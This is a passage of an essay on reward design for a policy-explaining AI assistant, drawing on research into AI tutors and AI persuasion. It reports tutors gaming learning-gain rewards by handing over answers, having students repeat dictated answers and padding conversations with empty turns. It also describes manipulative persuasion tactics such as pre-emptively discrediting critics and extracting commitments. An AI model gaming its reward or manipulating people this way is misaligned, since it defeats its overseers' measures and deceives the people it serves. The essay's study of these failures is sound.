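normalized gain = (after − before) / (1 − before).

A resident whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has a normalized gain of 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which means she gained half the points she was missing. Someone who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 also gets 0.5.

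The correction makes luck matter more for people who start near the top of the scale. On a ten-question test, a resident who goes from nine right answers to ten gets the maximum gain of 1, which could come from a single lucky guess. A designer should use longer tests or leave out people who start with nearly perfect scores.

### A reward for telling the answer

Developers have trained AI systems on this target mainly in mathematics tutoring. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor, which later work calls TutorRL, on conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation, the student model tried the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. If *s* is the share of correct attempts, the reward, apart from a small term for formatting, was

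reward = *s* − λ × (1 if any judge rejected the conversation, otherwise 0).

The judges were language models prompted to check whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The weight λ set the size of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the tutor's surest way to raise *s* is to state the answer and let the student copy it. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues set λ to 0, the student's success rate rose by 36.2 points over the conversation, and the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, compared with 29.3% for the untrained model. With λ at 0.5, the success rate rose by 30.9 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 25.1% of conversations. With λ at 1.5, the figures were 21.2 points and 5.4%.

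Choosing λ is hard because the right value depends on how well the honest method works. Suppose telling the student the answer brings *s* to 1 and good hints bring it to 0.6. If λ is 0.5, telling earns 0.5 and hinting earns 0.6, so training favours hints. If the student is weaker and hints bring *s* only to 0.4, the same λ favours telling. A small change in λ can also have unexpected effects. The tutor gave away more solutions when λ was 1 than when it was 0.75.

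### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test so that telling would no longer raise the score. Their training method, EDUARDO, differs from TutorRL in three ways.

Macina and colleagues tested the student on a different problem from the one the tutor had discussed. They used a language model to write 8,671 pairs of problems that share a method but have different numbers or a different story. In the first problem of one pair, *m* is a root of *x*² − 2*x* − 7 = 0 and the student has to find *m*² − 2*m* + 1. The equation gives *m*² − 2*m* = 7, so the answer is 8. In the test problem, *r* is a root of *x*² − 5*x* − 4 = 0 and the student has to find *r*² − 5*r* + 10. The answer is now 14, so a student who remembers only the 8 gets it wrong.

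During the test, software also replaced each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and left the student's unchanged. The student model has no lasting memory, so its own messages are the only notes it can use. A student that wrote "*m*² − 2*m* equals 7, so I can substitute that" can use the same step again, but one that only replied "okay" when the tutor explained the whole method has no useful notes.

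Finally, each conversation had to pass two gates, each decided by a majority of three votes from a language model. A tutor failed the correctness gate if it said something false, told the student a correct step was wrong, or left a mistake uncorrected. It failed the handover gate if it stated the answer before the student reached it, named the key method before the student had tried anything, or left the student only arithmetic to do. It also failed this gate if it turned the key step into a question, such as "what do you get when you factor out *x*?"

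The score comes from 16 attempts at the test problem without tutoring (*before*) and 16 after the conversation (*after*). The gain *g* is

- (after − before) / (1 − before) if the student improved,
- after − before if not.

The full reward is then

- *g* × *e* if both gates pass and *g* is positive,
- *g* if both gates pass and *g* is zero or negative,
- −0.2 if either gate fails.

The factor *e* is 1 for concise conversations and shrinks when the tutor's messages or its private reasoning are too long. If every message were twice the limit of 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), *e* would be 0.5. A persuader trained this way would get less reward for overwhelming its listener with claims.

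Suppose the student solves the test problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the conversation and 10 of 16 after it. Then *g* = (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5, and a concise tutor that passes both gates gets 0.5. A tutor that states the answer gets −0.2 no matter how well the student does.

The formula weights gains more heavily than losses. A tutor that raises one student from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers another from 0.5 to 0.25 earns 0.5 and −0.25, for an average of 0.125, even though the students' average score has not changed. A council would not want an assistant to earn a positive score while confusing half its residents. In this example, dividing each loss by the student's starting score would change the −0.25 to −0.5 and bring the average to zero.

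### What the gates contributed

Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor (4 billion parameters), leaving out one part of the method each time. They tested every version on new problems with the tutor's words hidden. A separate scoring model also compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same point in recorded lessons.

| Training method | Gain | Solution handed over | Scored above the human teacher |
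|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem in training | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in about twice as many conversations, but the measured gain was almost the same. This student model did about as well on the new problem whether it had worked out the first one or copied the solution. Giving away the solution no longer raised the score, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. The 13% in the third row is unreliable because more than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't reveal the solution.

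Macina and colleagues ran each version only once, so the smaller differences may be chance. The doubling of handovers is large enough to take seriously, so a designer can't infer good teaching from a good score, even on a new problem. The full method doesn't guarantee good teaching either, since the 4-billion-parameter tutor still handed over nearly a third of solutions. The 27-billion-parameter version did so in 9% of conversations, the same share as before training, while its gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

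Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. In a separate set of lessons, requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. Training didn't explicitly reward requests for justification, but they get the student to write down reasoning that remains when the tutor's words are hidden.

The tutor completely stopped asking the student to work alone. The benefits of independent work appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered one problem and ended in a test. The council's assistant could also stop encouraging independent work. If its reward depends on a test at the end of each chat, that reward won't rise when it suggests that the care worker read the traffic report herself and come back with questions. Testing her again a week later, or rewarding the assistant over several conversations,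 would let training reward that suggestion.

During development, some tutors gamed the test by telling the student the answer and asking the student to repeat it. Because the answer then appeared in the student's own words, it was not hidden. Macina and colleagues made such dictation a reason to fail the correctness gate. Other tutors filled the conversation with empty turns and got credit for improvement that the student made alone.

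A designer could instead reward teaching that looks good. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor on a language model's ratings of each conversation for qualities such as accuracy, Socratic guidance and emotional support. The reward included no test of the student. An outside model judged the trained tutor much better at not leaking answers. But a reward like this can teach a tutor to behave like a good teacher whether or not anyone learns, so it works better alongside a test than in place of one.

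EDUARDO's students were also language models. Developers can train simulated students to behave more like people, but only trials with people can show whether people learn.

### Trials that took the AI away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students. One resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The other was a tutor with instructions meant to protect learning, and gave hints designed by teachers. During practice, grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version and 127% higher with the tutor than with no AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

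A reward based on practice grades would thus have favoured both versions over no AI, including the one that left students worse off.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect after about 15 minutes. In its second experiment, 585 adults solved 11 fraction problems, and some of the adults had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. On three further problems without help, the AI group got 71% right and the control group 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers got 65%, while those who had asked for hints got 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between answer-seekers and hint-seekers may partly reflect other differences between them, though all the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand.

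The apparent benefit of tutoring also depends on which question students answer afterwards. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a student got a question wrong, the software offered a written hint, a text chat with a human tutor, or a text chat with Google's LearnLM model. The student then tried the same question again and later moved on to a new topic.

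| Help received | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring beat the hints by more than 25 points on the repeated question, but on the next topic the human tutors beat the hints by 4.5 points and LearnLM beat them by 10. Much of the apparent benefit was help with the repeated question, which is what TutorRL's reward measured. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors is uncertain, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. Human tutors checked every message LearnLM wrote and changed about a quarter of them, so the trial doesn't show how LearnLM would do alone.

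*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors working without supervision. The analysis covered 2,383 people who took a practice section of the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate study. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. The researchers swapped the order of the two tests for some participants, so that an easier second test wouldn't be mistaken for learning. People with AI tutors gained about 6 points more than those who watched videos, or roughly two extra right answers out of 27. The average for human tutors was within a point of the average for AI.

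The benefit can extend over a whole course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned classes totaling 7,200 students either to use AI tools their own instructors had designed or to wait a term. Exam scores, mostly from supervised exams on paper, rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Student satisfaction didn't improve (the estimate was slightly negative), so satisfaction ratings would have missed the benefit, as self-rated knowledge did in Contractor and Reyes's study.

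These results are good evidence that AI can teach people things they can later use without it. They are weaker evidence for learning gain as a training target, since none of these trials rewarded a tutor for its students' scores. Lasting effects are also uncertain. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the AI group's lead shrank from 7.2 points to 3.9 after a week, and the smaller lead could plausibly be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier studies and found an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations.

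A council would also have to deal with dropouts, because residents don't have to finish a test. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor for school science, 929 students took the first test but only 644 took the last one. The AI group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but a larger share of the control group had dropped out, which could have biased the result. An assistant rewarded only for people who complete the second test could raise its average by boring slower learners until they leave. The council could prevent this by counting each person who leaves as a gain of zero.

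### A test that both sides can pass

To use this target for the congestion charge, the council needs a test on which an informed supporter and an informed opponent would get the same score. It shouldn't ask whether the charge is a good idea, or reward an answer that only a supporter would give. It could include questions like these:

- Name three things a driver might do instead of paying, and say how each would affect traffic inside and outside the zone.
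- The council exempts anyone who starts work before 7. What happens to the predicted fall in traffic, and to the money raised?
- Two towns introduce the same charge. One has frequent buses and the other has an empty ring road. In which would you expect more traffic to move to other streets, and why?
- Traffic falls in the first year and returns in the third. Give two explanations and say what data would help you choose between them.

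The care worker can answer all of these questions and still think the charge is unfair to people on early shifts. If she starts at 7:15, understanding the exemption might strengthen her objection.

The council can check the test before using it by giving it to well-informed people on both sides. If supporters and opponents who do equally well on the other questions differ sharply on one, that question probably measures opinion and should be removed. This check is stricter than asking both sides to approve the answer key, as with tests of belief accuracy, because the results can reveal biased wording that people overlook.

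### Explaining only one side

Even a balanced set of questions can reward one-sided teaching if the designer averages the results. Suppose half the questions are about how a charge reduces traffic and half are about how it can fail. An assistant that explains only the successes might achieve a normalized gain of 0.8 on the first half and 0.1 on the second, for an average of 0.45. An assistant that covers both might achieve 0.4 on each half, which averages 0.4. The first assistant gets the higher reward, and its listeners probably come away more favourable to the charge than they would after a full account.

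Rewarding the lower of the two gains would instead favor the balanced assistant, which would get 0.4 while the one-sided one would get 0.1. This rule is suitable only for disagreements about how things work. A disagreement about fairness has no mechanism to test people on, so the council would need another way to check that the assistant covers each side's reasons.

The assistant can also teach to the test. EDUARDO's test problems are solved by the same method as the problems the tutor discusses, so a tutor can succeed by drilling the steps. The council's assistant might learn that every test includes an exemption and teach residents to write "traffic moves to the exempt hours" without explaining why. Northcutt and colleagues kept the second test from their AI tutors and told them not to speculate about it. But the tutors knew which exam they were preparing people for, so some of the gain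 may come from skill at taking that exam. A council can vary the structure of its questions as well as the numbers, and keep some question types out of training. If scores don't rise on those, residents have only learned to answer the types used in training.

### Freedom to disagree

An assistant rewarded only for how well a resident understands a policy gets the same reward whether she ends up opposed or in favour. This removes the direct incentive to push people towards a position. A resident may still change her mind, and learning how the policy works may give her good reason to.

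On the evidence from replications, a council can test its residents' understanding of a policy without expecting the test to make their views more moderate. *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013) reported that people who tried to explain how a policy works became more moderate, while people who only listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. If that effect were reliable, asking residents to explain how a policy works would itself mildly persuade them towards the centre. But later replications found that explaining a policy made people less sure that they understood it without moderating their views. FORRT's record of attempts to repeat published studies lists another failed replication from 2023, in which people who articulated their understanding took more extreme positions.

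The methods that make tutoring effective also partly answer the process-based objection. A tutor that gets the student to do the reasoning relies more on the student's judgment than one that supplies a conclusion. But questions can steer people too. "Wouldn't you agree that cleaner air matters more than a few pounds?" is effectively an assertion. EDUARDO's handover gate already treats a question that contains the key step as telling the student that step, and a persuader could apply a similar rule to questions that presuppose a verdict.

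Copying the rest of the gate would be a mistake. If the care worker asks whether traffic fell in other cities, an assistant that replies "what do you think?" wastes her time. Even the students in the LearnLM trial lost patience with questioning, and 44% of the human tutors' edits slowed or shortened it to avoid exasperating them. An assistant for adults should give people facts when they ask for them and only ask questions about their reasoning from those facts.

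The council also can't learn from the test why a resident holds her view. She may understand exactly how the charge would work and still support it because the assistant was pleasant to her. The council could record attitudes without rewarding the assistant for changing them, and look for large shifts among people whose understanding hardly improved. Such shifts would suggest that something other than understanding persuaded them.

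## Testing whether a new belief survives counterargument

The council can learn more about why the care worker supports the charge by arguing with her. If she followed the evidence on traffic, she should have something to say when an opponent disputes it, but if she changed her mind because the assistant was pleasant, she will have little to say to a good objection. A designer who accepts this reasoning can reward the assistant when the beliefs it produces survive counterargument.

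### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains his analogy that a weakened counterargument prompts a person to build defences, much as a weakened germ prompts the body to make antibodies. His early experiments used beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as that they should brush their teeth after every meal. Some participants read arguments for the belief, while others read objections to it with replies. When both groups later read a strong attack on the belief, the second group kept more of their belief.

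Banas and Rains reviewed many such experiments in 2010 and found that the protection also extends to counterarguments that nobody had answered in advance. This complicates using resistance as a sign of good reasons, because a person who fends off an unfamiliar objection may have learned either to think better about the subject or to expect attacks and reject them.

Researchers have since used inoculation against misinformation, and they disagree about which of these it teaches. The reanalysis of games such as Bad News mentioned above pointed to general caution. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved people's ability to tell credible content from manipulative content. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*,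 calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier result. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies in which inoculation made people better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true from false, unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

In an experiment that Lumsdaine and Janis published in 1953, students heard a recorded programme arguing that the Soviet Union would need years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. A one-sided version gave only supporting arguments, while a two-sided version also discussed opposing ones. Both persuaded students at first. A week later, some students heard the opposite case, which removed nearly all of the one-sided version's effect but left most of the two-sided version's. Later reviews found that raising objections generally makes a message more persuasive if the speaker answers them, but can make it less persuasive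 if the speaker doesn't.

To explain such results, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued in the 1980s that people sometimes weigh the merits of a message carefully and sometimes rely on cues, such as the speaker's charm or the number of arguments. Attitudes that come from careful thought should last longer and resist attack better. Their theory remains influential, but a large replication project in 2016 failed to reproduce one of its classic findings, that the quality of an argument matters more to people who enjoy thinking. A revised version of the replication succeeded a year later.

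In the British debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think critically than the human persuaders' short, slow ones. If so, under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the AI's effects should have faded faster. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted 2,782 participants, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, a value indistinguishable from zero. The AI therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because message speed only roughly indicates how carefully people thought about what they read.

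### Persuade, wait, challenge, measure

To run the test, the council records a resident's belief, lets the assistant talk with her, and records it again. It then waits, perhaps for a week, presents the best opposing case it can find, and asks her once more. The obvious score is

retention = (belief after the challenge − starting belief) / (belief after persuasion − starting belief).

This score mixes up fading with giving way. It also penalizes the assistant for the strength of the opposing case, which would lower support even among people who had never met the assistant. The council can separate these effects with four randomly assigned groups. Suppose all of them start at an average of 40, and the assistant raises the residents it talks with to 60. A week later, the averages are:

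| | No opposing case | Opposing case |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with the assistant | 54 | 45 |
| Chatted about gardening | 40 | 34 |

Among residents who heard the opposing case, those who had talked with the assistant are still 11 points above those who had not, so 55% of the original 20-point effect survives. The effect lost 6 points over time and only 3 to the challenge. The simple formula understates retention, putting it at 5 / 20 = 25%.

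Measuring retention as a percentage also favours assistants that change people's attitudes only slightly. An assistant that moves people by 4 points, all of which remain after counterargument, scores 100%, while one that moves them by 20 points, of which 11 remain, scores 55%. Rewarding the number of points that remain avoids this, but it brings the target closer to attitude change, measured later and under harder conditions.

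### Lasting is not the same as resisting

AI researchers have mostly measured whether a new belief persists by waiting and asking again. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported an unusually lasting effect in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence with some of them for three rounds, while others discussed a neutral topic. Belief fell more in the group that argued with GPT-4 Turbo than in the control group, by 16.8 points in the first study and 12.3 in the second.

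The researchers recontacted participants from the first study after 10 days and after 2 months. Their beliefs had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. The effect was still 12.7 points even assuming that the 14% who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original beliefs.

The journal *Science*, which published the work, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They sent *Science* corrected results, which they say match the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. The journal was still evaluating these when it issued the notice. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper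 that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding will therefore probably stand, even if some figures change.

The finding shows only that the change in belief persisted. In the follow-ups, participants reported their beliefs again, but nobody presented them with the case for the conspiracy theory. They may have come across such arguments during the two months, or they may have stopped thinking about the subject.

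There is better evidence that participants' new beliefs rested on reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade still lowered conspiracy beliefs by 11.6 points. Of the versions tested, only the one told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument differed clearly from the standard persuader. Similarly, in ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, which studied 1,224 Americans, a conversation that answered participants' arguments lowered belief more than simply telling them they believed a dangerous conspiracy theory.

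Even so, people can accept good evidence without learning to handle the next argument themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) draws that distinction in its title. The care worker might remember for months that traffic fell in other cities and still have no answer when an opponent says the traffic later returned.

Persistence also varies a lot by subject. Conspiracy beliefs remained weaker for two months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on political attitudes remained after one month. People probably keep hearing arguments about housing and immigration from every side, while few regularly hear arguments about the Moon landings. This might explain the difference, but it is a guess, because the studies also differed in their participants and questions.

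### People who heard both sides

The full test needs an opponent to argue against the new belief. In the closest AI experiment, Costello and colleagues used a second conversation to correct the false claims made in the first, which reversed the conspiracy beliefs the AI had promoted. More often, researchers have shown people both sides at once.

A one-sided persuader might do well on retention because it makes people more confident, even when they are wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims. Some read an AI debate, and others heard from a single AI adviser. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, the single adviser raised confidence considerably more than the debate did. Someone who has become more certain of a mistake will probably be harder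 to correct.

People's confidence appears to be more informative after they have heard both sides. Carro and colleagues pooled participants' judgments after AI debates and found that 61% were correct overall, compared with 74% of those held with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A designer could therefore include an opponent in the original conversation, not only in the test.

Presenting both sides may also make people more willing to listen to the assistant. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave a balanced chatbot an average trust rating of 5.49, compared with 5.17 for one that reinforced their views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. But an assistant can easily abuse this trust by mentioning an objection without giving it fair weight.

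### Closed minds score well

Retention has a more basic flaw. Suppose Anna and Ben both go from 40 to 70 after talking with the assistant, and the council then tests them with two rebuttals. The sound one is that official counts show traffic returned within three years in several similar cities. The specious one is that nobody should believe the traffic forecast because the councillor behind the charge is a keen cyclist.

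| | After persuasion | After the sound rebuttal | After the specious rebuttal | Average retention | Difference between the drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 68 | 68 | 93% | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Ben | 70 | 50 | 66 | 60% | 20 − 4 = 16 |

Anna keeps 28 of her 30 points after either rebuttal. Ben keeps 10 of his 30 after the sound rebuttal and 26 after the specious one, an average of 60%. Anna scores higher on retention, although Ben is the one responding to the quality of the argument. Ben scores higher if we instead measure how many more points each person loses to the sound rebuttal than to the specious one.

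People like Anna are not rare. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from a public website where visitors could argue with the conspiracy-debunking AI. The visitors were self-selected, some were surely joking, and there was no control group. The most common pattern, at 9%, was reporting 100% certainty both before and after the conversation. An assistant that made supporters of the charge equally immovable would score nearly perfectly on retention.

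The difference between the drops is a good diagnostic, but it would be a poor reward. Suppose the assistant tells Cara that congestion charges always cut traffic permanently, and she also goes from 40 to 70. She falls back to 40 when the official counts contradict what she heard, but stays at 70 after the remark about the cyclist. Her difference is 30 points, nearly twice Ben's. Cara has reacted sensibly, but the assistant would get the highest reward for overclaiming.

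To avoid this, a judge has to decide how far each rebuttal ought to move a properly informed supporter, not just which one is sound. If the judge expects a drop of 15 points from the traffic counts and none from the remark about the cyclist, the errors are

- Anna: 13 + 2 = 15
- Ben: 5 + 4 = 9
- Cara: 15 + 0 = 15.

Ben now gives the assistant its best score. The judge would also need to read the conversation. If the assistant had already told Anna about the returning traffic and she had taken it into account, she would be right to stay near 70 when she heard it again. A rule that always required a drop would penalize the assistant for having already raised the objection.

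Real residents can't hear both rebuttals from the same starting point, because the first affects how they hear the second. The council could give each rebuttal to a random half of its residents and compare the averages. It would then know whether the assistant tends to leave people open to good arguments, but it couldn't score any single conversation this way.

### Teaching models when to give way

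Developers ran into the same flaw when trying to make language models harder to mislead. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. Each reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus the points earned by the replies that followed from it.

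For example, one model correctly says that Shirley Bassey recorded three James Bond themes, and its partner suggests Paul McCartney. Disagreeing leads to more correct answers than giving in, so training favours disagreement. If the model had said McCartney and its partner had corrected it, training would have favoured giving in. The researchers balanced the two kinds of example and compared the result with models that had trained on only one kind. These are the figures for a large Llama model:

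| Training | Stayed right under misleading pressure | Became right after a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept a correction. In another test, the researchers asked the models whether they were sure of their answers. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. Accuracy went from 43.9% to 43.5% for the model trained only to resist, and from 73.2% to 73.4% for the balanced model. The two trained models therefore retained nearly the same share of their accuracy, but the balanced model answered far more questions correctly. In some training runs, the model trained only to resist had learned to refuse to answer.

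Whether the balanced model changed its answer depended mainly on the probability it assigned to each of the two answers, not on how confident its partner sounded. This is a sensible basis for changing an answer, but it offers little protection against a falsehood that already seems plausible.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) takes the same approach. Its training examples reward a model for answering correctly at the start, refuting misleading arguments and accepting sound ones. It also scores resistance and receptiveness separately after each round of persuasion, so that a good average doesn't obscure a model's stubbornness.

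The number of times a belief is challenged can affect whether it survives. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), researchers waited until GPT-4o had made a correct clinical decision, then repeated the same pressure for ten turns without adding new information. Plain disagreement changed 22.7% of decisions, but most of those changes lasted only about one round. Insisting on a particular wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but the changes lasted longer and left the lowest final accuracy, 84.1%. The first change typically came between the fourth and sixth rounds, so a test with a single challenge would have missed many of the changes. People may not react this way to repetition, but a council could still let an opponent reply more than once and record residents' beliefs after each reply.

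### Who decides which rebuttals are sound

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could tell good persuasion from bad because trivia questions have known answers. The council has no answer key for arguments about the charge. Where facts settle whether a rebuttal is sound, it could write one and reward belief accuracy directly, which is simpler than the test with two rebuttals. That test is more useful where the evidence is mixed but people can still recognize a bad argument, though its result then depends on the judge.

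A judge who favours the charge may call a serious objection specious, and training will teach the assistant to make residents resist it. The council could keep only the rebuttals that both sides classify the same way. This would leave out the most disputed ones, as with the answer key for factual claims.

Alternatively, the council could take a rebuttal that both sides accept as sound and write a flawed copy of it. The copy might cite traffic counts from before the charge began, or draw a conclusion about air quality from figures on bus fares. Both versions would have the same length, tone and number of claims, so residents couldn't tell them apart by style. The judges would then have to agree only on the original and on how far it should move people. But some residents would hear an argument that the council knows is bad, and the council would have to correct it afterwards.

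A panel of judges should probably vote before discussing anything. When Carro and colleagues took majority votes of their human participants' judgments after AI debates, accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. Letting people deliberate after a debate added nothing to accuracy. Panels made of copies of one language model did worse. In groups of three, a lone judge with the correct answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the correct one only 18% of the time. In panels of seven that mixed different models, judges in the minority were more likely to correct an error (28%) than to abandon a correct answer (11%). These panels judged factual claims, not rebuttals, but the results are a good reason to use several different models in an automated panel.

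### Discrediting critics in advance

An assistant can also raise retention without giving residents better reasons, for example by telling the care worker that the charge's opponents take money from car park owners and will soon send her misleading figures. When she meets an opponent, she may dismiss him before hearing his evidence.

Even a vague warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models may have motives to persuade and may select information to favour one side. This warning reduced the attitude change from a later AI conversation by 48%. Telling people which way the model would argue made no detectable difference, so general suspicion seems to have been enough. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning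 also makes people resist accurate persuasion that would have done them good, and they say that future work should make people more discerning instead of more sceptical.

In that experiment the warning was true. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested, while labelling it as AI did little. But a persuader could give the same kind of warning about an honest critic. Zhang (2026), in *Alternative science against the corrupt elites*, notes that people who spread health misinformation increasingly accuse others of censorship. A listener who believes the accusation has a reason to distrust any later correction.

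Arguments backed by good evidence may lose less of their effect when people are warned that someone will try to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them lowered the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs by an estimated 1.8 points. That could be chance, but the estimate is imprecise enough that the true reduction could be 6 points, about half the effect.

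The council can check for this kind of gaming by varying who appears to make the opposing case. Some residents would read it under the name of a known critic, and others would read the same words with no name. If those who see the name keep much more of their new belief, they are probably reacting to the critic and not the argument. The council would need the same comparison among residents who never used the assistant, since some residents will already distrust the critic. It could also penalize the assistant for unsupported remarks about opponents' motives.

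The assistant could instead make it embarrassing for residents to change their minds, for example by asking them to announce their support to neighbours. AI systems can already apply this kind of pressure, at least as their listeners perceive it. In a fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher than professional canvassers on whether it had used commitment escalation, which means getting someone to agree to a small step and then a larger one. Extracting a promise may keep a resident's stated support high even after she has come to doubt it privately.

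### Weak opponents

Whoever chooses the opposing case can strongly influence the score. A developer that wants high retention can pick a weak objection, or one that the assistant has just refuted. The assistant can also raise the score during the conversation by presenting a weak version of the opponents' argument and refuting it. McGuire's experiments suggest that this would help residents resist the serious version too.

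The council should therefore have the charge's opponents write the challenge, and should finalize it before the assistant talks to anyone. It should also test the challenge on residents who have not talked with the assistant. In the four-group example, the challenge lowered these residents' support from 40 to 34, so it had some force. If their support had stayed at 40, high retention among residents who had talked with the assistant would be very weak evidence that the assistant's effect survives counterargument.

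Choosing the challenge only by its effect would bring back the problem with attitude change, because the most effective opposing case may contain invented evidence. An independent checker should first remove false claims from the opposing case. Otherwise the assistant could lose reward because an opponent misled residents about something the assistant had explained correctly.

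## Asking persuaded people afterwards whether they approve

The care worker could still support the charge after hearing every objection, but be furious to learn how the assistant persuaded her. A designer can ask whether she approves of the assistant's methods, but her answer will depend on what she knows about them at the time.

Suppose the council asks her three times whether she approves. At the end of the conversation, she says that the assistant was pleasant and helpful. A year later, the charge is in force, her bus comes earlier, and she says she is glad she supported it. The council then explains that training had rewarded the assistant for raising support, and that the assistant had guessed from her messages that she was a mother and so told her about a nurse who now gets home before her children's bedtime. When the council asks again, she may reply that she still wants the charge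 but that nobody should have talked to her like that.

Her first answer expresses satisfaction, and her second expresses approval of the consequences. She judges the influence itself only in her third answer, so only that answer bears on legitimacy. The process-based objection is about how the assistant changed her mind, which she didn't know until the council explained it. She may also judge the influence more favorably than its consequences. If an honest assistant tells her there is a 70% chance that traffic will fall and it rises, she may regret her support but have no complaint about the assistant.

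### Ratings at the end of a conversation

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to collect, and chat services already collect it through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with what happened in the conversations. The study, led by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgment, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025.

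The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average, and so did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often by sending a personal message that Claude had written. Some of these users said afterwards, "it wasn't me".

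The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. The high ratings are harder to dismiss. Someone who has just come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't see the belief as a mistake, so a rating given at that point partly measures how convincing the model was. Most such users in the study kept believing.

### Hindsight simulation

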